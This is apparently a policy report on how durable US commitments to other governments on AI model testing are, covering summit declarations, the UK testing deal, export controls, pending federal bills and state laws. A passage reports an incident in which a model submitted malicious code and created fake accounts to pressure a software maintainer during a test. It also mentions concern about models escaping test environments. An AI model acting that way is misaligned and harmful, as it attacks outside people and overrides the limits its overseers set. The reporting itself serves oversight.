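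Breaking a promise damages a state's reputation only if others notice, and a breach involving AI is much harder to notice than a nuclear explosion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out what it would take for one country to trust another's model tests. Testers would have to know that they were examining the same model that the company trains or sells. Both sides would need protection against spying during the test. The tests would also have to measure the danger properly, which evaluation science often could not yet do. Chip features that run only code both sides have approved could help with the first two problems, though perhaps not against a determined intelligence service.

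Scher and Thiergart judged in late 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of development. They were still hopeful, because in-person data center inspections, interviews and whistleblower protections can replace a good deal of the missing technology. These methods need only the host government's permission, and they would also work for a friendly country that just wants to know whether American testing is continuing.

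On the whole, the record favors shared interest over legal form as the best predictor of whether a promise lasts. But a foreign government can't observe the interests of a president who has not yet been elected. Legal form protects it if it guesses those interests wrong, and how much protection it needs depends on L. A country that would lose only some convenience if a promise failed can rely on a good record and a clear view of what is happening. One that would lose its ability to test dangerous models should want a statute, or keep its own testers.

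Another way to manage the risk is to make promises for shorter periods. Finke recommends a fixed initial period for an AI agreement, and four months' notice for a country that withdraws early. Finke bases the notice period on how quickly a rival could catch up, since the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build. A president in 2026 could similarly offer allies a renewable two-year testing promise. It would expire before the next president took office, so its credibility wouldn't depend on the election. But the current president could still break it, and it would only be useful to a country whose investment paid off within those two years.

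## What has the United States promised other states about AI, and what stands behind it?

Most of what the United States has promised other governments about AI since 2023 concerns talks, research or its own weapons, so it can keep those promises without much help from American companies. Two arrangements do need that help: joint testing with Britain, and the channel for AI incidents agreed with China in September 2026. No statement clearly obliges the US government to stop a company from building or releasing a model. The closest commitment is one that companies themselves made in Seoul in 2024.

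### What the Biden administration agreed to

At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that they would work together to identify the risks. Each country remained free to choose its own policies. The Biden administration carried out its part at home mainly through Executive Order 14110. Trump's revocation of that order did not affect the declaration, because the United States had promised only to cooperate and could keep that promise while doing far less than before.

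The agreement with Britain was more practical. In April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum under which their countries' AI safety institutes would develop common tests, consider exchanging staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The institutes could test unreleased models only if developers provided them, and the memorandum gave neither government the power to require that. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide unreleased models to the American institute.

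In Seoul in May 2024, the United States, nine other countries and the EU promised to support safety institutes and connect them. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members and the United States as chair. Its first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so the members did not need any company's permission. Testing an unreleased model together would have been much harder, because the developer would have had to trust several governments with it.

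Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed in Lima that November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president can keep this promise more easily than the others because nuclear forces belong to the government. The promise also has some support in law. In the defense act that Biden signed the following month, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A later president cannot repeal that declaration by order, but it is weaker than an enforceable ban.

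### The companies' promise in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level of severe risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

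This is the clearest promise to refrain in any of these texts, but companies made it, so the US government would break no promise of its own if a company ignored it. The companies also set their own thresholds and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge not to train models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. That did not clearly breach the Seoul text, which leaves the details to each company.

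California has since given the Seoul commitments some legal backing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A foreign government relying on the commitments therefore gets more protection from this state law than from anything the White House has signed. But SB 53 lets a company revise its framework, and the law then enforces only the revised version.

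### What happened to these promises after January 2025?

The Trump administration did not formally renounce the Biden-era statements, but it showed a change of attitude at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration that China, France and India supported. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A year later, in New Delhi, the United States endorsed a mild summit declaration, although the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said there that the administration rejected global governance of AI.

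The network of institutes continued in a form that suited the new administration. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States remained a member, but Britain's institute became the coordinator. Other countries still act on what they agreed in Seoul. For example, Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI security institute, which the legal research group LawAI says fulfills a commitment Germany made there.

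Joint testing with Britain continued. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments signed a technology deal that included cooperation between their institutes. A week later, NIST described that cooperation in much the same terms, promising joint work on measurement standards and on understanding the most advanced models. The deal was not legally binding, and the United States paused it in December amid trade disputes. The institutes kept working together and published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 the following July.

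Testing continued despite the pause, but the pause showed that a government can use an AI promise as leverage in a dispute about something else, in this case food standards and digital taxes.

### The dialogue and incident channel with China

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round is known to have followed before Biden left office. After their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi announced a new dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

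*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange to take place *by* November, while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange *in* November. Both governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which either could do by sending a few officials to a meeting.

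The incident channel is more demanding. In a comparable agreement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each government owned its weapons and would normally have been the first to know. If a commercial AI model breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, an engineer at the company that developed it may be the first to know, and the White House can only pass on what the company tells it.

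*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a July 2026 case in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders during a cybersecurity test. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody suffered any real harm. If the maintainer had been Chinese, Washington could have warned Beijing only after Anthropic or the British government told it about the attack.

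Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). This is the closest domestic counterpart to the channel, but it creates no legal duty unless a statute supports it. The Defense Production Act might provide that support if Congress renews it. California already requires companies to report serious incidents, but to a state office that has no part in talks with Beijing.

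Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours, so Beijing is better placed than Washington to learn of an incident. But the September statements don't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or oblige either government to share what it learns.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither phrase specifies what a developer would have to do or stop doing, so no one can name the law that would deliver these guardrails or say what would count as breaking them.

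Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The president could keep much of such a promise himself, since he commands the armed forces. A Pentagon directive already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the defense secretary can rewrite it, and "appropriate" is looser than Bessent's "always".

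The administration's dispute with Anthropic gives other states reason to doubt the US promise of human control. When the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models in fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Pentagon may have objected to a supplier setting its rules rather than to human control. Still, a Chinese official could fairly ask why it fought a contract term consistent with that promise.

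### What Britain's compact would require

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue common safety standards, as Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. On 30 November Burnham named the project the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

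The United States has not promised to join. If it did, disclosure and independent checks would both require American developers to act. The pledges that six companies made at the White House in September provide for an outside auditor, but the auditor's findings go to a committee of each company's own board. Trump would need either the companies' consent or a law requiring disclosure to send those findings to other governments.

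The table sets each American undertaking beside what would have to deliver it.

| Undertaking | What it needs from developers | What stands behind it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Nothing specific | Agency budgets and research; the main executive order is gone |
| Testing agreement with Britain, 2024 | Early access to models | Testing agreements that companies can leave |
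| Seoul statements and the network of institutes, 2024 | Little, unless members test closed models | The commerce secretary's willingness to take part |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Nothing | The president's command and a policy statement in law |
| AI dialogue with China, 2026 | Nothing | Officials' time |
| Incident channel with China, 2026 | Prompt reports of incidents | An October demand for reports, on an unclear legal basis |
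| "Joint guardrails", 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Human involvement in military decisions, 2026 | Little | A Pentagon directive; no published agreement |

### Did the June export controls cut off foreign governments?

Foreign governments lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, when the company switched them off for all users. The ban on foreign nationals included people who work for allied governments, but even an unpublished exception for those people would have been of little use while the models were off.

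According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the controls removed that access within days. Chatham House says Washington also restricted access for foreign safety institutes. When officials let selected organizations use Mythos again on 26 June, all of them were American.

Britain tried to negotiate an exception. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) describes Downing Street officials contacting people across the US administration, without much success. Someone familiar with the talks said there were "security issues to consider". Britain got the public model back on 1 July, when every other country did, so its close relationship with Washington does not seem to have shortened the wait.

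It is unclear whether the British institute kept any private access in those weeks. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and by the end of July it had run the Mythos 5 tests that led to the incident described above, so any damage to its work was probably brief. But the letter gave no end date, so the institute could not have known that in mid-June.

### How a White House request reached British testers

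The next interruption affected foreign testers specifically. In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organizations but not to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra model the same week. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access but did not explain why it had left the institute out.

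Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, two days after Trump and Burnham met in New York. It reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official justified the request on the grounds that the companies were American and that the White House had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. The stated aim was to make American systems secure before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

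According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Once a model is on general sale, British testers can try it much as any customer can, but they lose the chance to find flaws before release and possibly access to versions with weaker safeguards. They lost all access to Mythos 5.1, which was never on general sale.

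American agencies have a reasonable case for going first when a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Each additional tester is another place from which someone could steal the model, and a government may want to repair its own networks before testers abroad get access. But a short head start would meet that concern without excluding a close ally's testers for weeks, particularly when those testers have helped the companies by finding flaws.

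The White House dropped the request by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that developers could again share unreleased models with Britain. Butcher credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The interruption is usually put at 17 days, counted from Politico's report, but for Mythos 5.1 it lasted at least five weeks, counted from the model's release.

No published document seems to have accompanied the request or its reversal. Britain had nothing to invoke when access stopped, because its 2024 memorandum was with the US institute, its agreements with the companies were voluntary, and the White House had not promised not to interfere with them. A company could have refused a request, but Anthropic had spent 18 days under export controls that summer and knew that the commerce secretary had reserved the right to reimpose them.

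### Does the secret framework bar sharing with other governments?

Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework for government review of new models stops companies from sharing those models abroad. In October, Conner listed this among the questions the administration had left open by refusing to publish the framework's text.

The published evidence supports an American head start more than a ban. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government's review comes before any release to "other trusted partners", which could include a foreign institute that receives a model early. The British defense and security think tank RUSI calls this a "preview of the preview" in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, with the US government ahead of every other organization and country.

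The September request fits that reading, since officials asked companies to wait for the American review, not to exclude Britain permanently. If the official was right that this had been the policy for every new model, the framework may contain a rule about the order in which governments get access. The October reversal would then suggest that officials can waive the rule. It's also possible that no such rule exists and the cyber director's office just made a request. The difference matters to an ally, which could plan around a fixed 30-day delay but not around a decision that officials make afresh for each model.

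By contrast, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself or through independent experts. Companies that refuse can face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These powers apply to models on the European market, so a company can keep back a model it has not yet released there. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Even so, a White House official cannot remove the office's legal powers by calling a company, although a US export control could leave the company with conflicting legal duties.

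### How other governments judge American reliability

Narayan, a British minister, complained in June that the whole country had lost the world's most advanced AI through "a decision taken in another country". Ingham reports that Narayan concluded that Britain needed its own AI capability. Key (2026) warned in the New Statesman article *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that repeated bans would leave British companies that build on American models a step behind.

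Chatham House was more concerned about the restrictions' effect on cooperation. It argued that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis, without making the United States any better prepared for one. RUSI concluded that Washington can cut allied users off from a frontier model overnight. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, raised similar worries, writing that the secret framework does not reassure US allies or even adversaries.

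European governments have mostly expressed their doubts through policy. The European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package that includes support for European AI tools and computing infrastructure. At the G7 summit in June, the idea that countries should not depend on American companies "loomed large", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, but leaders also knew they could not ignore the best models or rely only on their own.

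China's complaints have been about chips more than model testing. In June 2025, its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seriously violating a three-week-old trade truce, citing new American guidance on AI chips and a halt to sales of chip-design software. Trump had accused China of breaking the same truce three days earlier. In July, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi took a more measured tone at the 2026 Washington summit, insisting that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

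These judgments come from interested parties. A British minister who wants money for domestic AI has reason to stress how unreliable the Americans are, and Chinese officials have reason to portray the United States as the side that breaks agreements. But Britain's actions support what its ministers say. It has set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, and in October Narayan was preparing to make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. The reporting requirement would let the British government learn of attacks on British systems without waiting for the US government or an American developer to report them.

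Some US companies have tried to offer reassurance that the US government has not offered. After Trump's tariffs of April 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there. Going to court could delay a suspension, but a company generally has to obey a valid order while contesting it, as Anthropic did in June.

Countries that cannot afford a frontier developer can hedge more cheaply with open models, whose weights they can download and keep. RUSI points to Singapore, whose national program builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and expects American restrictions to push more countries in that direction. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a downloaded copy. But to know what the strongest American models can do to its networks, a ministry that runs Qwen on its own computers still needs access to those models or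 the word of someone who has tested them.

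## What would make these arrangements harder to undo?

Congress could make government testing of AI models more durable by writing it into a statute. By early December 2026, its members had proposed four bills that would do at least part of this, but none had become law. State and European laws already impose some duties on developers that no president can revoke. A treaty backed by domestic law could also make the US arrangements much harder to undo. Better-drafted agreements would help a little.

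Most of these options would protect testing fairly well if a future administration lost interest in it, but much less well if the administration tried to stop it.

### Writing the institute into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the Commerce Department's testing institute into statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation and stop a commerce secretary from closing it without going to Congress.

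The bill authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the institute's 2026 appropriation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called his own bill's figure insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the institute would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire.

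The bill would protect the institute's existence better than its work. It does not appear to require developers to hand over models or the institute to publish its findings. A secretary who disliked testing American models could keep the institute open and have it study only Chinese ones. A statute also would not prevent the institute's experts from leaving. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, left around the same time as its director, Chris Fall, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

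House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Bills that would bind developers

The other three bills would give the government power over the companies themselves. The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. It grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June, which would have written the institute into law with $100 million a year for three years. They introduced a narrower version in July. It used the same threshold as Biden's reporting duty, 10^26 training operations, and its duties rose with the size of the company, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains:

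- every developer above the threshold would publish reports on new models and tell the government about safety incidents;
- developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit;
- roughly five of the largest companies would also retain a licensed private organization to assess them continuously.

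The July text did not mention the institute. It gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an office created in one line of the definitions section. The LessWrong post points out that the commerce secretary alone would appoint this official, although the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. The text authorized no money for the office and gave it no special power to hire experts, yet gave it only 180 days to write most of the necessary rules.

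Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the new version with two bills from early December. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. It is still a discussion draft, from House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy.

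| Bill | Who would oversee testing | Access to models | What outsiders would see | What the executive would still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Science bill | The institute, with up to $20 million a year authorized | No new duty on developers, apparently | Nothing new is guaranteed | Leadership, priorities and publication |
| FRONTIER Act | A new Commerce office, with no money authorized in the July text | Licensed private assessors | Safety frameworks and model reports, with some redactions | Who runs the office, and whether to block a model |
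| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce regulator | Private assessors, with approval needed before release | At least that a model on sale had approval | Whether to approve a model |
| SAFE AI Act | A Commerce regulator, with new powers for the institute | Government evaluators, before internal or public use | More disclosure by companies | The safety standards, and whether to block a model |

All three would let the US government block a dangerous model. That power would support a promise of restraint to other countries, but it would do little for a government worried about losing access, since US officials could use it to repeat the events of June 2026. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to make any restriction on a model, under whatever law, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It argues that without public rules, a president could secretly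 give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, so the government could stop models well before it had finished writing standards for when to do so. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would start in July 2028, six months before the next president takes office. Many of the new evaluators might still be on probation when that president arrives, as most of the institute's staff were in February 2025.

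### After the November elections

Democrats take over the majority in January 2027. The four bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for an AI law (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Not all of industry opposes such a law. Two days after the vote, Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026) reported that the technology group Chamber of Progress had asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards.

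President Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. In 2025 he called for a single federal standard to replace state AI laws, but none of the three bills that bind developers would create one. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the sponsors would need many Republican votes. The modest House Science bill has the best prospects of getting them, since every committee member who voted supported it. Of the three binding bills, the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and the other two have none.

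### Duties that come from other governments

A developer's duties under state law continue when White House policy changes. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the clearest case, and Anthropic is an example of how it works in practice.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and still describes it as voluntary. In December 2025 it added a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The framework explains how the company assesses dangers including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over its own models, and how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

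Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy in February 2026 without needing permission or breaking any law. It can also revise its SB 53 compliance framework, but the law requires it to publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days. California's attorney general can sue if Anthropic doesn't follow the version in force. SB 53's requirements took effect 11 months after Trump ended federal reporting, and they did not change when federal policy toward Anthropic's models changed twice in June 2026.

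Foreign governments can read the framework but cannot enforce it. They also do not receive the incident reports, which go confidentially to California's emergency services office. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary each year, which would at least show whether companies are reporting anything.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. The overlap between state laws makes them harder to undo as a set, because a company that persuaded one legislature to repeal its law would still have to comply with the others.

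The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but well below California's. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

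European law can also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the AI Act. But member states and the European Parliament have to approve changes to the law, and a new American president has no part in that decision.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state AI laws, and members have tried repeatedly. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges.

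The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI advised against passing the draft in that form, but thought a version with a narrower override of state laws and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Some conservatives objected to any override. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called the idea a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

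Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September also combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. Two days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, in a letter posted by ARI (2026). By December the sponsors of the three main bills had come to agree, and none of the bills would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

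A federal law that replaced the state laws would leave enforcement of every duty to the federal administration alone. If a later president declined to enforce it, the states could not fall back on their own laws.

### Better agreements without a new law

The government and the companies could improve their testing agreements tomorrow if they wanted to.

As a first step, the parties could agree to give six months' notice before ending an agreement, with a copy to allied institutes. The current agreements are not known to contain a notice period. A court probably would not enforce the clause, but a sudden exit would then openly breach a written promise, and an ally that received notice would have time to hire its own testers.

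They could also promise to publish a minimum, such as a notice within 30 days of a major release saying whether the institute had tested the model and for which kinds of danger. The notice would give little help to attackers, and other governments could tell from a missing one that something had changed. Officials broke no publicly known promise when they paused the institute's reports in June 2026. The agreement could let either side post the notice, so that the company could publish it if the government would not.

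Companies can make agreements directly with foreign institutes, as several have with Britain's, and these would survive the closure of the American institute. But they proved weak in September 2026, when the White House asked companies to withhold new models. A company could at least promise to tell the foreign institute whenever Washington makes such a request, unless the law forbids it, so that British testers would not have to learn from the press why a model was withheld.

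Independent assessors inside companies are the newest option. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors the following month. It can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

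The six companies that signed the White House accord in September are also hiring auditors. On 3 December, they and the leaders of Trump's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies are supposed to have external safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews in January. The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the accord is still nonbinding and its auditors report to each company's board. METR's reports are more useful to another government because that government can read them.

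| Feature | What a foreign state keeps if Washington loses interest | What it keeps if Washington objects |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Time to build a substitute | Very little |
| Minimum publication | A warning when testing stops | A notice from the company, if no order forbids it |
| Direct agreement with a company | Its own tests | Possibly nothing, at least for some weeks |
| Assessor inside a company | Published findings from a private body | Probably the same, unless officials classify the findings or press the company |

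A company can end any of these arrangements, and one that never joined has no obligations under them. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, favors independent monitors inside companies but argues that only legislation can require every company to have them. The coalition letter similarly argues that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow.

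### How a treaty got inspectors into private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for a promise between states that depends on private companies. Many ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so the treaty's members had to let international inspectors into commercial plants. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, but that alone did not require American companies to admit inspectors.

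Congress supplied the missing link with an implementing act in October 1998. It works roughly as follows.

1. Companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts declare this to the Commerce Department. The bureau in charge is the one that later collected reports from AI developers.
2. The department passes the declarations to the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague, which chooses plants to inspect.
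3. American officials escort the inspectors. If the owner refuses entry, the government can ask a judge for a warrant, which satisfies the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.
4. Companies that obstruct an inspection face penalties, and the law protects their trade secrets from public release.

Inspections of American commercial plants began in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. The chemical industry's main trade association had supported the treaty, partly because member countries were going to restrict chemical trade with those that stayed out.

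Congress can also weaken a promise in the law that carries it out. The act lets the president refuse an inspection that he thinks would threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. A president could also withdraw from the treaty with 90 days' notice. The domestic law would remain until Congress repealed it, but the foreign inspectors would lose their right to inspect. No president has withdrawn, though the White House has changed parties five times since 1997.

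A similar AI treaty would require companies to declare their training runs, much as they did under Biden's order, and would need a statute giving inspectors access. Inspections would be harder than at a chemical plant, where inspectors can check a tank against an agreed list of substances, because governments have no agreed list of dangerous model abilities and no standard test for them. The risk of theft would also be greater, since anyone who copied a model's weights would have the entire product.

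### Laws that nobody carries out

A president who dislikes a statute can sometimes decline to enforce it. In April 2024 Congress voted by large majorities to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. On 20 January, the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban. He kept extending the delay for about a year, until the owner gave up control of the American business.

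The statute still did more than an executive order would have, because it stayed on the books and kept pressure on the owner to sell. But for that year, a foreign government relying on the law would have found it valid but unenforced. Underfunding can have much the same effect. An AI regulator with a mandate from Congress but only ten employees could not test every important model.

### The case for keeping arrangements flexible

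AI changes faster than laws usually do. If Congress had written the July 2023 pledges into a statute, it might not have covered models that escape from a test environment, which became one of the main worries of 2026. The institute could move into hacking tests and classified work partly because no statute fixed its tasks.

Numerical thresholds have the same problem. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that pace continued for two years, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take:

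10^26 ÷ 2^3 ≈ 1.25 × 10^25

Its successor would be just as capable but fall far below the threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not have corrected for this.

Delegating the details to an agency helps only somewhat. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a licensing system for AI models would need a new statute, because courts expect Congress to give clear authorization before an agency takes on a question this important. They think such a system could probably survive a free-speech challenge. They are more worried that agency rulemaking may be too slow for AI, which would make even a well-drafted law outdated in practice.

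Legislation also risks making the wrong thing permanent. Obernolte could not say how much money the institute needed or how many experts it should hire, and a low limit written into law could hold it back for years. Companies may also be franker in voluntary testing, since the technical partner they are talking to cannot fine them.

These are good arguments against writing test methods or computing thresholds into a statute that only Congress can update, but much weaker arguments against putting the rest into law. An institute could still change its hacking tests if the law required notice before it was closed, and a rule requiring it to name the models it has examined would not go out of date as models improved. Congress could require access to models before release, six months' warning before any change to that access, and a short public notice of each test, while letting the institute's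 scientists decide what to test for.
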